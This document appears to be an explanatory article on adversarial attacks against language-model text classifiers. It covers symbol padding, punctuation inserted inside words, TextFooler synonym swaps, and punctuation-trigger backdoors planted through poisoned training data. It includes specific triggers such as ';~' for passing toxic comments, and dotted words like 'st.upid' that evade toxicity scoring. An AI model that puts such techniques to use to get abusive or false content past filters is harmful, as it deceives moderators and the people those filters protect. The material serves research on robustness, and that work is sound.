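# Steering Text Classifiers with Meaningless Symbols

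## How a text classifier reads symbols, and how attacks on it are measured

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of writing, for example marking an email as spam, a film review as favourable, or a comment as unfit to publish. Developers train most classifiers on texts that people have already labelled. A large language model can do the same job from an instruction, but small dedicated classifiers are still used because they are fast. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, a guide for practitioners, Roitman (2026) reports that specialised models take 10 to 70 milliseconds per decision and a large language model takes half a second to five seconds, but warns that the gap depends on hardware and input length.

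Adding a punctuation mark, a special character or even an invisible character can change the label that a classifier returns, though the addition means nothing to a human reader. Often this happens because the symbol lands inside a word and splits it. Other symbols are harder to explain because they leave every word intact and still push the prediction towards one particular label, whichever class the text belongs to. Explaining how a meaningless mark can carry information about a label starts with what the classifier computes with in place of words.

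### From characters to a label

The review "A thin plot, but the cast is superb." is a string of 36 characters, but a neural network can only do arithmetic on numbers. As Meister (2026) explains in *TokEval*, a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and a lookup table can then supply a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. The vocabulary could consist of single characters, but the sequences would be long and take more computation to process. Nearly all current language models use subwords instead, keeping common words whole and splitting rarer ones into pieces.

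Many experiments on symbols use BERT, a language model from Google, as the classifier. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, trained it on unlabelled books and Wikipedia articles, and showed that adding one output layer and training it briefly on labelled examples turns it into a classifier. Its tokenizer, WordPiece, has a vocabulary of 30,000 entries. As Song, Salcianu and colleagues (2020) describe in *Fast WordPiece Tokenization*, it first splits the text at spaces and punctuation marks, treating each mark as a separate word. Then it finds the longest vocabulary entry that matches the start of a word, cuts that off and repeats on the remainder, so "johanson" may become "johan" and "son". If it cannot build a word from its entries, it replaces the whole word with a single "unknown" token.

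The review comes out as ten tokens: *a*, *thin*, *plot*, the comma, *but*, *the*, *cast*, *is*, *superb* and the full stop. The comma has a row in the lookup table, just as *superb* does. The numbers in both rows come from the same training procedure, and the table doesn't record which row belongs to a word and which to a punctuation mark. In *Using Punctuation as an Adversarial Attack on Deep Learning Based NLP Systems*, Formento, Foo and colleagues (2023) rely on the fact that, under WordPiece, a punctuation mark maps to an embedding, the usual name for such a vector.

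Typing an asterisk after the full stop adds an eleventh token with its own vector and leaves every word unchanged. This is called padding. Within-word insertion changes the word itself. For example, typing a hyphen inside "superb" replaces the vector for *superb* with vectors for the fragments.

Other tokenizers can join a symbol to the word after it. *Faster Superword Tokenization* (2026) explains that the splitting rule OpenAI introduced for GPT-4o keeps a leading character that is neither a letter nor a digit with the word that follows, so the parenthesis in "(can't" ends up in the same chunk as "can't". Whether a symbol gets its own vector therefore depends on the tokenizer as well as the symbol.

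BERT adds two vectors to each token's own, one for the token's position and one for the segment it belongs to (some tasks use two texts at once). Adding a symbol to the front of a review therefore also shifts every later word by one position, which slightly changes that word's input vector.

A special classification token also stands at the front of every text. In the smaller of the two main versions of BERT the vectors pass through 12 layers, and in each layer every token's vector takes in information from the tokens on both sides of it. The vector that comes out at the front position, 768 numbers long, represents the whole text. Call it C. The output layer holds one list of weights for each label, w₊ for "positive" and w₋ for "negative", and multiplying C by each gives the two scores:

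score for positive = w₊ · C

score for negative = w₋ · C

margin = score for positive − score for negative = (w₊ − w₋) · C

If the margin is above zero, the prediction is "positive", and if it is below zero, the prediction is "negative". A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities; with two labels, the probability of "positive" is 1 / (1 + e^(−margin)). As an invented example, suppose the review about the superb cast scores 2.1 for positive and 0.6 for negative. The margin is 1.5 and the probability of "positive" is 82%. If adding the asterisk lowers the margin to −0.5, the probability falls to 38% and the prediction flips. The change in the margin caused by the symbol is called the shift, and here it is −2.0. One should expect some shift by default, because the asterisk's vector goes through the same layers as the words' vectors and nothing in the design holds its effect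 at zero.

All this assumes that the symbol reaches the tokenizer, but developers often remove punctuation first. *Patronizing and Condescending Language Detection in English and Mandarin* (2026), for example, replaced all characters except English letters and punctuation with blanks, then deleted the punctuation, on the ground that reducing noise makes relevant information easier for a system to pick out. An asterisk added to a text would never have reached its BERT model.

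Cleaning can remove useful information, though, because some punctuation bears on the label. *The Text Classification Pipeline* (2025), a survey, gives the example "You are late! Hurry up!", which sounds less impatient without its exclamation marks. It also cites a study that kept "up" and "up!" as separate dictionary entries so that training could give them different vectors. In *Emotion Detection with Transformers* (2024), a comparison of models that label texts by emotion, deleting punctuation and very common words could make the classifiers worse. The suggested reason, that such marks convey emphasis and sentiment in context, is a plausible guess. If it is right, a classifier that ignored every symbol would lose useful information, and it is not automatically a fault for a punctuation mark to carry information about the label.

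### Adversarial examples

*Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (Huq and Pervin, 2020) defines an adversarial example as an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. The classifier F gives the right label for the original, F(x) = y, but F(x + δ) ≠ y for some alteration δ that stays below a size limit. The definition comes from work on images, where one can change every pixel by an amount too small to see. Words can't be changed by such small amounts, so *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) replaces the size limit with a similarity requirement. The altered text must change the prediction, and its similarity to the original must stay at or above a threshold. It should also read naturally, and people should give it the same label as before. A review with a row of asterisks after it easily meets the requirements on meaning and human label,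 but does worse on naturalness.

How an attacker finds a good alteration depends on what they can see. An attacker with access to the model's internals can compute gradients, which give the rate at which a small change in each input vector would change the score, and use them to find which words matter. An attacker who sees only the scores has to query the model with altered texts and compare the results. If the model returns only the label, the attacker can't tell whether an alteration has helped until the label changes.

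The names for these levels of access are not used consistently. "White-box" reliably means access to the internals, but Jin and colleagues call an attacker who sees the scores "black-box", while Formento and colleagues call this attacker "gray-box" and use "black-box" for one who does not get the scores. Two black-box results can therefore involve attackers with very different information, so it is safer to state what the attacker sees.

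Attackers also differ in their goals. Some only need the classifier to be wrong, while others need it to predict a particular label. Huq and Pervin call these non-targeted and targeted attacks. With two labels, the distinction disappears for any single text because only one wrong label is available, but it matters across a collection of texts. Suppose a positive review has a margin of +2 and a negative review has a margin of −2. A symbol that damages the words might move these margins to −0.5 and +0.5, making both predictions wrong. A symbol that carries label information for "negative" might instead subtract 3 from each margin, giving −1 and −5. The positive review is then misclassified, but the negative review keeps its correct label, with more confidence than before. That symbol is therefore useless to an attacker who wants negative reviews classified as positive.

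### Scoring an attack

Experimenters usually run an attack on a fixed set of test texts and sort the outcomes into three piles. Some texts the classifier gets wrong from the start, and the attack skips them. On the others it either succeeds in flipping the prediction or fails. Formento and colleagues give the two standard formulas:

after-attack accuracy = failed attacks / all texts

success rate = successful attacks / (all texts − skipped texts)

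Suppose a classifier mislabels 160 of 1,000 texts before an attack, and the attack flips 600 of the remaining 840. The attack's success rate is 600 / 840, or 71.4%. The classifier still labels 240 texts correctly, so its after-attack accuracy is 240 / 1,000, or 24%. This equals its original accuracy (84%) multiplied by the share of attacks that failed (28.6%).

After-attack accuracy depends on the classifier's original accuracy as well as on how often the attack works, so it can mislead a reader who doesn't know the original accuracy. A classifier that starts at 60% and loses half of its correct answers ends at 30%. One that starts at 90% and loses six in ten of its correct answers ends at 36%, which looks sturdier even though the attack on it worked more often.

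Three further numbers measure how much an attack changes the text and how often it runs the classifier. The share of words changed should be low, since a heavily altered text is easier to notice. The number of queries is how many times the attacker had to run the classifier per text, and an operator may well notice many near-identical submissions. The semantic similarity score comes from a separate encoder model, commonly Google's Universal Sentence Encoder, which turns the original and the altered text into one vector each. The score is the cosine of the angle between them, with 1 for identical texts. It is used in place of human judgement, but it is unreliable when the alteration is a symbol rather than a word.

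### TextFooler

TextFooler, which Jin and colleagues published with code, is the attack that later work most often uses for comparison. It replaces words with synonyms and needs the classifier's scores but not its internals.

The program first ranks the words by importance. It deletes each word in turn, runs the classifier on the remaining text, and measures how far the probability of the correct label drops. This drop is the word's importance, unless the deletion flips the prediction, in which case the program adds the rise in the probability of the new label. In the example review, suppose deleting "superb" lowers the probability of "positive" from 82% to 30%. The probability of "negative" then rises from 18% to 70%, so the importance of "superb" is 0.52 + 0.52 = 1.04. Deleting "plot" might change the probability by 0.02. The program excludes very common words such as "the" from the ranking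 because replacing them tends to make the text ungrammatical.

The program then goes through the list from the top. For each word, it collects up to 50 of the nearest words with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, using vectors that other researchers had built for finding synonyms. It discards those that are a different part of speech from the original word. It puts each remaining candidate into the sentence, runs the classifier, and discards any candidate that takes the sentence's similarity score below the threshold. If any remaining candidates flip the prediction, the program keeps the one with the highest similarity score and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the probability of the correct label the most and moves on to the next word.

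In one of the published examples, a complaint describes characters in "contrived situations" who are "totally" estranged from reality. Replacing the quoted words with "engineered circumstances" and "fully" changed the classifier's label, though a person would hardly notice the edit.

Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 randomly chosen texts from each of several collections. These are their results for BERT as a classifier:

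| Texts | Average length (words) | Accuracy before | After-attack accuracy | Words changed | Similarity score | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (film reviews, one sentence) | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 0.65 | 166 |
| IMDB (film reviews, full length) | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 0.86 | 1,134 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 0.74 | 827 |
| AG's News (news topics) | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 0.57 | 357 |
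| Fake News (real or fake articles) | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 0.76 | 4,403 |

Much of this effect comes from the ranking. When the researchers replaced the same share of words but picked them at random, after-attack accuracy on the short film reviews was 68.3% instead of 11.5%, and on the news topics 80.8% instead of 12.5%. So BERT stays fairly accurate under random rewording, but not when the scores guide the edits. The similarity threshold also limits the attack. Without it, accuracy on the short reviews dropped further, to 6.2%, and the average similarity score fell to 0.58.

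For the last row of the table, it was easy to get real articles classified as fake and much harder to get fake articles classified as real. After-attack accuracy cannot show this difference because it pools the two classes, so anyone looking for label information has to break the results down by class.

To test whether the altered texts kept their meaning, human judges looked at 100 altered one-sentence reviews mixed in with originals. Their labels for the two versions agreed 92% of the time, they rated the similarity of meaning at 0.91 out of 1, and their grammaticality ratings fell from 4.22 to 4.01 on a five-point scale. This is good evidence that those reviews kept their meaning, but the researchers had aimed them at an LSTM, an older kind of network. The reviews aimed at BERT needed somewhat more changes (16.7% of words against 14.9%), and no judges checked those.

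TextFooler starts over with every text. It makes hundreds or thousands of queries for one review, and the results are of little use for the next. It also needs good synonyms, which Formento and colleagues point out may be hard to find in specialised fields such as biology or law. With a symbol that shifted the margin the same way on every text, an attacker would not need synonyms or most of the searching. Formento and colleagues had already reported in 2021 that some symbols, added to a text as padding, can attack a classifier with little further optimisation.

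## Symbols that push a prediction towards one label

An attacker who wants to reuse one symbol on many texts needs it to move the margin in the same direction each time. Write m(x) for the margin of a text x, and x + s for the same text with the symbol s added at some fixed place, say the end. The shift is then

shift = m(x + s) − m(x)

A symbol carries label information if its shift has the same sign on texts of both classes. It carries information for "positive" if the shift is above zero on both positive and negative reviews, and for "negative" if the shift is below zero on both.

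The definition covers only how the classifier behaves, not where that behavior came from or whether the symbol is actually more common in one class. The word "superb" would easily meet the definition, and an asterisk might.

In a real classifier, the shift will rarely have the same sign on every text, because the symbol's effect depends on the surrounding words. An experimenter therefore has to average the shifts within each class, and should also report the share of texts on which the sign held, because an average shift of +0.3 could come from a few texts on which the symbol had a large effect.

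### Steering compared with damage

In an invented example, a classifier correctly labels two positive and two negative reviews. Adding symbol A raises every margin by 0.8. Adding symbol B moves every margin 0.6 towards zero, so any margin less than 0.6 from zero changes sign.

| Review | Margin before | With symbol A | With symbol B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, clear | +2.0 | +2.8 | +1.4 |
| Positive, borderline | +0.5 | +1.3 | −0.1 (flips) |
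| Negative, borderline | −0.5 | +0.3 (flips) | +0.1 (flips) |
| Negative, clear | −2.0 | −1.2 | −1.4 |

Symbol A flips only the third review, from negative to positive, which leaves accuracy at 75%. Symbol B flips the third review the same way but also flips the second from positive to negative, which leaves accuracy at 50%. B is the stronger attack by after-attack accuracy, but only A pushes predictions towards a single label. Someone who wants negative reviews to pass as positive can add A to every review they submit without turning a positive prediction negative, as B would.

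Counting the flips in each class distinguishes the two symbols here, since A flips one of the two negative reviews and neither positive one, while B flips one of each. The count can mislead, though, because a symbol of this strength only flips texts whose margins are already near zero. If the positive reviews had margins of +2.0 and +1.5 and the negative ones −0.5 and −0.3, B would flip both negative reviews and neither positive one, which would look like steering towards "positive". The margins would show otherwise, since B would lower those of both positive reviews by 0.6. An attacker who sees only labels can't make that check, and would have to look for positive reviews that are equally close to the boundary.

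Many symbols probably do some of each. Let d₊ be a symbol's average shift on positive texts and d₋ its average shift on negative texts. Then one can split the effect into two parts:

push = (d₊ + d₋) / 2

damage = (d₋ − d₊) / 2

Symbol A has a push of 0.8 and no damage, and symbol B has no push and a damage of 0.6. A third symbol lowers positive texts by 0.2 and raises negative texts by 1.0, so its push is 0.4 and its damage is 0.6. It leans towards "positive" overall but fails the definition because its two shifts have opposite signs. In general, the product of d₊ and d₋ equals push² − damage², so the signs agree exactly when the push is larger in size than the damage. The definition is therefore fairly strict, and reporting both averages preserves more information than reporting only whether a symbol passed.

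A pure push, such as symbol A's, has the same effect as moving the classifier's threshold from 0 to −0.8. If every text contains the symbol, the order of the texts from most negative to most positive doesn't change. But an attacker adds the symbol only to their own texts, so those move up relative to everyone else's.

Attackers steered classifiers by inserting words before anyone tried symbols. *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled* (2017) describes an attack on a topic classifier that inserts text to raise the confidence for a chosen class and, ideally, lower it for the original one. Adding a fact in parentheses changed one prediction from "Album" with 99.9% confidence to "Company" with 94.0%. Adding an invented fact changed another from "Means of Transportation" to "Film" with 90.2%. The attack inserts text that a reader could do without, because adding many class-specific phrases would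 make the result harder to read. Words can have an understandable connection with a topic, but it is much less clear how a stray symbol could be connected with a favourable review.

### The 2021 study

Formento, Ng and Foo (2021) reported in *Special Symbol Attacks On NLP Systems* that some meaningless symbols push a classifier's prediction towards one label. They presented the work that July at IJCNN, a conference on neural networks. They started from the objection that TextFooler and BERT-Attack, which uses BERT to propose replacement words, sometimes ruin a text's readability and meaning by changing its words.

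The researchers call their technique Special Symbol Text Attacks, or SSTA. According to the abstract, it uses symbols that have "downstream task information associated with them". A downstream task is the job for which developers adapt a pretrained model, so for a sentiment classifier this information would be whether a review is positive or negative. They write that this association should not exist, and that placing such symbols in a sentence can perturb it "in a particular direction". This is close to the definition of label information, but it is unclear from the wording whether they checked the direction on both classes.

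In their 2023 paper on punctuation, Formento and colleagues write that the earlier attack used "model-specific" symbols as padding against classifiers with two labels. So an attacker apparently has to find suitable symbols for each classifier, but not for each text.

Neither the abstract nor this later description names the symbols or explains how the researchers chose them. The abstract also doesn't identify the classifiers or datasets, and it gives no figures, so it's unclear how large the shifts were. A shift of 0.1 that always has the same sign is interesting to a researcher but almost useless to an attacker, unless repeating the symbol adds to its effect.

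Formento, Ng and Foo also combined the symbols with TextFooler, using TextAttack, an open-source framework for running attacks on text models. They report that the combination can improve all the main evaluation metrics on three sentiment tasks and on fake-news detection. Adding a symbol could improve several metrics at once. Suppose a positive review has a margin of +1.5, and TextFooler's best replacements would lower it by 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4. TextFooler needs all three to get the margin below zero. If a symbol first lowers the margin by 0.9, the first replacement is enough, so the attack changes fewer words, makes fewer queries and keeps the text closer to the original. The combination also flips some reviews for which TextFooler alone would run out of words to replace before the label changed.

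However, this result is weak evidence that the symbols carry label information. A symbol that only damages the text also brings every margin closer to zero, and would help TextFooler in the same way. It would help on both classes, whereas a symbol that pushes predictions towards "positive" hinders an attacker trying to flip a positive review. An attacker needs at least two symbols with opposite effects to benefit on both classes, or must leave the symbol out where it does harm. In their 2023 paper, Formento and colleagues themselves improved on TextFooler by adding hyphens and apostrophes inside words. Those insertions break up the words, which can explain the gain without label information. The support for steering has to come from the tests of direction, which the abstract mentions in one sentence.

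Separate results for each class would be most interesting on the fake-news task, because TextFooler alone had trouble getting fake articles classified as real. A symbol that pushed predictions towards either "real" or "fake" would improve the pooled figures, but only one that pushed them towards "real" would help with those articles and so help someone get a false story past a filter.

In 2023 the same researchers, Formento and colleagues, listed the 2021 study among earlier works that "only casually explored punctuation" and did not show which symbols work best or whether the attack generalises. The study is therefore best read as a first report of the effect, and how common the effect is remains an open question.

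### Weakening a symbol by training

The study also proposes a defence, which the abstract describes as a simple adversarial learning technique aimed at specific symbols, without giving details. Adversarial training normally means adding attacked texts to the training set with their correct labels. For a padding symbol, the natural way to do this would be to add the symbol to texts of both classes.

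The loss, which is the quantity that training is meant to reduce, explains why this should work. For each text it is usually −ln(p), where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. The losses on the four invented reviews add up to 1.20 without any symbol and 1.42 when all four contain symbol A. Adding A lowers the loss on the two positive reviews but raises it by more on the two negative ones, because the loss rises more steeply as p gets smaller. Training on these texts therefore pushes the classifier towards a weaker response to A. If only the positive reviews contained A, the response would lower the loss, and training would strengthen it instead.

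Formento, Ng and Foo claim that their technique reduces the symbols' influence, not that it removes it. The technique is specific to each symbol, so the developer has to know which ones to treat. An attacker might switch to an untreated symbol, and they don't report in the abstract whether treating one symbol also weakens others. A developer whose task doesn't need the symbol could delete it from every incoming text, which requires no training.

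### From a consistent shift to label information

The 2021 study's argument has three steps: the symbol means nothing to a reader, it consistently shifts predictions towards one label, and the model must therefore have associated label information with it. Each step could be wrong for different reasons, so each needs its own controls.

It is safe to assume that a lone tilde adds no meaning to a film review, but a smiling emoji probably does. The obvious control is to show people the texts with and without the symbol. For their 2023 experiments with symbols inside words, Formento and colleagues had two reviewers label 100 altered reviews and rate each as similar to the original, dissimilar or ambiguous. They then measured the reviewers' agreement using Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is complete.

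The same design would work for padding, but labels alone are too coarse. Readers may label a complaint negative with or without its exclamation marks and still find it angrier with them, and a classifier's margin could rightly reflect that difference. It would be better to ask readers for ratings on a scale and show the symbol to only some of them. If their ratings move in the same direction as the classifier's margin, the symbol isn't meaningless.

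To show that the shift is consistent, an experimenter has to measure it on both classes, and on texts that weren't used to choose the symbol. Otherwise a symbol can look consistent by chance. Suppose a symbol is equally likely to shift the prediction up or down on any text. The chance that its shifts on ten texts all have the same sign is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.2%, so an attacker who tries 1,000 such symbols should expect about two to pass this test. Testing on fresh texts will rule out most of these, because the same luck is unlikely to repeat.

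Another useful control is to put a different symbol in the same place. Any added token takes a share of the model's attention and may shift the positions of the words. If an asterisk lowers the margin by 0.5 and a tilde, a semicolon and a plus sign all do the same, the effect comes from the extra token, not from anything the classifier has stored about asterisks.

This matters because dilution can look like label information. Suppose extra tokens weaken the influence of the words, so that every margin moves towards the value the classifier gives a text with no sentiment. That value need not be zero. If it is −1.0, dilution lowers the margins of the reviews at +2.0, +0.5 and −0.5 and raises only the one at −2.0. On a test set with many borderline negative reviews, the average shift would be below zero for both classes. The symbol would then meet the definition, even though any other filler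 would have the same effect.

Whether a consistent shift shows that the model associates a symbol with a label depends partly on what "associated" means. If it only means that the classifier responds to the symbol as it would to evidence for the label, the measured shift is enough. Showing that training linked the symbol to the label requires changing the training. An experimenter could remove the symbol from the training texts, or spread it evenly over the classes, then retrain the classifier and check whether the shift disappears. It would also help to train the classifier several times on the same data with different random starting values. If the symbol favours "positive" after one run and "negative" after another, its frequency in the data can't be the whole explanation.

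Those repeated runs are especially interesting because the symbols are described as "model-specific". This may only mean that the best symbols differ between, say, BERT and an LSTM, while each symbol still pushes both models towards the same label. Or it may mean that the same symbol pushes the two models towards different labels, which would suggest that the cause is in the models and not in the reviews.

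The abstract's remark that the association should not exist seems right if the symbol is equally common in both classes, since responding to it can only add error. If the symbol is more common in favourable reviews, the weakness is instead that the classifier relies on evidence anyone can type.

### Associations that an attacker plants

Symbols can also steer a classifier through a backdoor attack, in which the attacker tampers with the system beforehand so that a chosen trigger produces a chosen label. The classifier otherwise behaves normally. In SSTA, the attacker looks for associations that already exist, without tampering with the system first.

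The standard way to plant one is through the training data. Chen, Salem and colleagues (2020), in *BadNL*, set it out as follows. The attacker picks a target label c and a trigger t, inserts t into a portion of the texts, and gives each of these texts the label c. The model then trains on the clean and altered texts together. The attacker doesn't need to know the model's design or control how the training is done. Two numbers measure the result:

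attack success = share of texts with the trigger that the model labels c

preserved behaviour = share of clean texts on which the model agrees with one trained only on clean data

Some of their triggers are zero-width characters or control characters that don't display on screen. With these invisible triggers, the attack succeeded on 99.9% of IMDB film reviews, 99.3% of Amazon reviews and all of SST-5, a set of film reviews with five grades of sentiment. Accuracy on normal texts fell by 0.1% on the first two and rose by 1.5% on the third. In one example, an invisible character in the last word of a middling review made the model give it the highest grade with 99.99% confidence. In a two-label classifier, that confidence would correspond to a margin of about 9.2, far more than a push of 0.8 could produce from a neutral start.

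Sheng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Punctuation Matters! Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Language Models*, did the same with ordinary punctuation. Their method, PuncAttack, replaces existing punctuation marks with a fixed sequence of others. A full stop might become an exclamation mark, for example, but the words don't change. To find a natural place for the sequence, PuncAttack masks the existing marks and uses a BERT model to estimate how likely each new mark is in each position. It then picks the run of positions with the highest combined probability.

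The researchers poisoned 10% of the training texts. These are their results with BERT as the classifier:

| Texts | Trigger sequence | Target label | Accuracy without backdoor | Accuracy with backdoor | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News (news topics) | "!?" | World | 93.85% | 93.94% | 99.93% |
| Jigsaw (online comments) | ";~" | Not toxic | 93.04% | 92.68% | 99.66% |
| IMDb (film reviews) | "!.!;" | Negative | 93.92% | 93.48% | 99.92% |

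The Jigsaw backdoor would let its owner post abusive comments that the classifier passes as harmless. The accuracy columns show why the operator would probably not notice anything wrong beforehand. The success figures are not directly comparable with TextFooler's success rate. Sheng and colleagues compute them over a test set in which every text carries the trigger, and this set can include texts that already belonged to the target class. On Jigsaw, where they balanced the two classes, a trigger with no effect could therefore score about 50%. This hardly matters when the success figure is over 99%, but it would matter for a weak symbol.

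They use a sequence of marks because they think a single mark would make a poor trigger. Any one mark appears throughout a large collection of texts, so the model would have trouble recognising it as a signal. This is an intuition, but it fits how training works, because clean texts with the same mark and different labels would contradict the poisoned ones. A rare combination has few such counterexamples. The 2021 study claims that symbols can push a prediction towards a label without any poisoning, so it would be useful to know how common its symbols were in the training texts.

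A successful trigger also carries label information under the definition used here, because it moves texts of every class towards the target label. Testing the classifier's responses therefore can't prove whether an association was planted or accidental. The strength of the association is a hint, because planted triggers overcome nearly every margin and accidental associations are probably weaker. But an attacker could choose a weaker trigger, and some accidental associations may be strong.

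Inspecting the training texts is more informative, though it misses attacks that don't change them. *Training-free Lexical Backdoor Attacks on Language Models* (2023) describes a backdoor that works through the tokenizer, by either substitution or insertion, and needs no training. Its designers argue that it can compromise any language model that uses a tokenizer. Someone who finds a suspicious symbol in a downloaded classifier could retrain from a trusted model and tokenizer on texts they have inspected. This should remove a planted association, but one that comes from ordinary training on those texts will probably return.

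## Punctuation inserted inside words

A symbol inserted inside a word can cause a wrong prediction even if the symbol carries no label information, because it breaks up the word and the classifier may lose evidence it was using. To show that a punctuation mark has any further effect, one must first know how many errors this damage alone can explain.

### What a mark does to a word

Formento and colleagues give the example of a film review that describes a dark comedy's humour as sick and demented and ends "the movie is without intent". A BERT classifier labelled it negative. Changing "without" to "withou't" changed the label to positive. TextFooler got the same result by replacing five words, including "demented", which became "coot".

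"Without" is a common word with its own entry in BERT's vocabulary. After the insertion, WordPiece treats "withou", the apostrophe and "t" as three separate words, and cuts the first of them again, most likely into "with" and "ou":

| Text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| is without intent | *is*, *without*, *intent* |
| is withou't intent | *is*, *with*, *ou*, *'*, *t*, *intent* |

If so, the classifier has lost "without" and gained "with", which means nearly the opposite. The label alone doesn't show whether the flip came from the loss, the gain or both. In another example, the attack turned "red chair" into "r'ed c'hair", where the second word contains "hair".

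A rough sum separates the possible causes:

shift ≈ effect of the pieces + effect of the symbol − effect of the whole word

Each effect is an amount added to the margin. The sum is only approximate, because in BERT every token influences the others. For padding, only the middle term remains. For within-word insertion, the last term is often the largest, because attackers pick the words that matter most.

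Suppose that "superb" adds 1.5 to the margin of a positive review and "dreadful" subtracts 1.5 from the margin of a negative one. Suppose also that the pieces of a split word add nothing and each hyphen subtracts 0.2. Putting a hyphen into each word shifts the positive review's margin by −1.7 and the negative review's by +1.3. In the terms used earlier, the damage is 1.5 and the push is −0.2. The hyphen pushes the margin slightly towards "negative", but the larger effect of damaging the words makes this hard to see.

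### Dots in toxic words

Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) broke up words this way in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* to test Perspective, a service from Google and its sister company Jigsaw that scores how toxic a comment is. Its developers had collected millions of comments and asked panels of ten people to rate them. The New York Times planned to use it to flag abusive comments for its moderators.

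The researchers took nine toxic phrases from Perspective's demonstration website and altered the offensive words, usually by typing a dot between two letters. The toxicity score of a comment containing the word "stupid" fell from 86% to 2% when they wrote "st.upid". The score of another comment, which called some voters "idiots", fell from 90% to 12%. All nine scores started between 79% and 91% and ended between 2% and 20%.

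The loss of the offensive word explains these results better than the idea that dots push Perspective towards "not toxic", because ordinary misspellings without dots worked about as well. Doubling a letter to make "idiiot" lowered one phrase's score from 84% to 20%, and swapping two letters to make "stuipd" lowered another's from 89% to 17%. Perspective also gave most misspelled and random words a score of 34%, which fits the idea that it treats a broken word as an unknown one.

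Hosseini and colleagues found Perspective somewhat robust to random changes, so an attacker had to try several to find one that worked. But a change that worked on a word in one phrase was likely to work on it in others, so an attacker could build a dictionary of altered words that worked. Within-word insertions are therefore reusable too, though each dictionary entry covers only one word.

*Not-in-Perspective* (2026) reports that Perspective had not significantly improved since the 2017 study. However, it focuses on comments that negate an insult with the word "not", so it is weak evidence that inserting dots inside words still works.

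### Zéroe

The Perspective test demonstrated the effect on nine phrases. *From Hero to Zéroe* (Eger and Benz, 2020) measured it on thousands of texts and compared it with other ways of misspelling a word. Its benchmark contains ten attacks, including shuffled letters, missing vowels, keyboard typos and look-alike characters. For each word it alters, the "intrude" attack picks one symbol at random from a list of punctuation marks, special characters and the space, and inserts it between the letters.

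A single number, p, sets the strength of the attack. At p = 0.8, the program alters about 80% of the words and has an 80% chance of inserting punctuation into each gap between their letters. It chooses the words at random and never queries the classifier. The target was RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained longer and on more data.

At this strength, intrude and the look-alike attack were the two most harmful of the ten attacks on all three tasks. RoBERTa's performance fell by more than 80 percentage points on labeling each word's part of speech and by about 30 points on toxic comments. The drop on toxic comments was much smaller at p = 0.2 and p = 0.5.

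Eger and Benz attribute the damage partly to unknown tokens and partly to the extra length. RoBERTa accepts a limited number of tokens, so breaking words into many pieces can push the end of a long comment past the limit and out of the model's input. A writer could therefore hide the last sentence from the model by adding punctuation only to earlier words. Neither explanation involves label information.

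### The 2023 study

Zéroe places punctuation at random. Formento and colleagues studied how much more an attacker could achieve by choosing which words to alter and which marks to insert. They tested BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT (a smaller BERT), XLNet, an LSTM and a convolutional network. The five datasets cover film reviews (MR), pairs of sentences where the first may or may not imply the second (SNLI and MNLI), questions paired with passages that may answer them (QNLI), and pairs of questions that may be duplicates (QQP). Each test used 500 texts, and not every model was tested on every dataset.

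Their main attack modifies DeepWordBug, an earlier program that inserts, deletes, swaps and replaces letters. The modified version only inserts punctuation, and it needs the classifier's scores. It works in three steps:

1. It ranks the words by importance, much as TextFooler does.
2. For the top word it builds a list of candidates, each with one mark in one position. With two marks to choose from and six gaps between the letters of "without", there are 12 candidates. It skips one-letter words and very common ones.
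3. It runs the classifier on the candidates and keeps the most damaging one, provided the semantic similarity score stays at 0.8 or above. If the label hasn't changed, it moves to the next word.

The researchers then compared this attack, using only hyphens and apostrophes, with TextFooler and with a combination that could choose either a synonym or a mark for each word. These are the after-attack accuracies for BERT:

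| Dataset | Accuracy before | Punctuation | TextFooler | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (film reviews) | 83.8% | 17.4% | 9.4% | 7.6% |
| MNLI (implication) | 82.8% | 9.6% | 12.2% | 4.2% |
| SNLI (implication) | 91.2% | 7.2% | 14.0% | 3.2% |
| QNLI (questions and passages) | 91.2% | 24.4% | 22.6% | 18.2% |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 90.4% | 45.2% | 42.2% | 41.2% |

On the film reviews, BERT classified 419 of the 500 texts correctly before the attack and 87 afterwards, so the attack succeeded on 79% of those 419. It altered 18% of the words, or three or four in a review of average length, and ran the classifier 75 times per text. TextFooler was stronger on these reviews but needed 119 runs per text. On both implication datasets, the two punctuation marks were more effective than TextFooler's synonyms.

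Combining the attacks gives a small advantage on film reviews. The difference between 9.4% and 7.6% is nine reviews, which could easily be chance. But the combination did better than TextFooler in 14 of the 15 pairings of model and dataset, all except RoBERTa on film reviews, so the gain is probably real.

The researchers also combined punctuation with SememePSO, a slower word-replacement attack that searches with a population of altered texts. After-attack accuracy for BERT on the reviews fell from 7.0% to 6.0%, while the number of runs per text fell from 4,951 to 988. The drop in runs is not all due to punctuation, because the researchers cut the population from 60 to 5 and the number of rounds from 20 to 2 for the combination. They similarly limited TextFooler to 20 synonyms per word instead of 50 when they combined it with punctuation, and that result shows that marks can more than make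 up for the missing synonyms.

### Damage that favours one label

BERT kept about half of its correct answers on the duplicate questions, far more than on any other dataset. Formento and colleagues suspect that the attack works in only one direction there, because breaking a word in one question makes a matching pair look different but is unlikely to make an unrelated pair look the same. They did not test this, but suggest doing so with curves that separate the two kinds of error.

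If they are right, the damage to the word itself favours one label. Any mark that breaks up a word would push question pairs towards "not duplicate", possibly in both classes, since unrelated questions look even less alike when one contains a broken word. The mark would then meet the definition of label information, although a random letter in the same place would have the same effect. Toxic comments are probably similar, because a few words usually make a comment toxic and no corresponding words make one harmless. Film reviews are a fairer test, because positive and negative reviews both depend on words that a mark can break.

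An experiment on within-word insertion therefore needs two controls. One swaps in a different symbol, as in the control for padding, and the other breaks the word without adding a mark, for example with a space.

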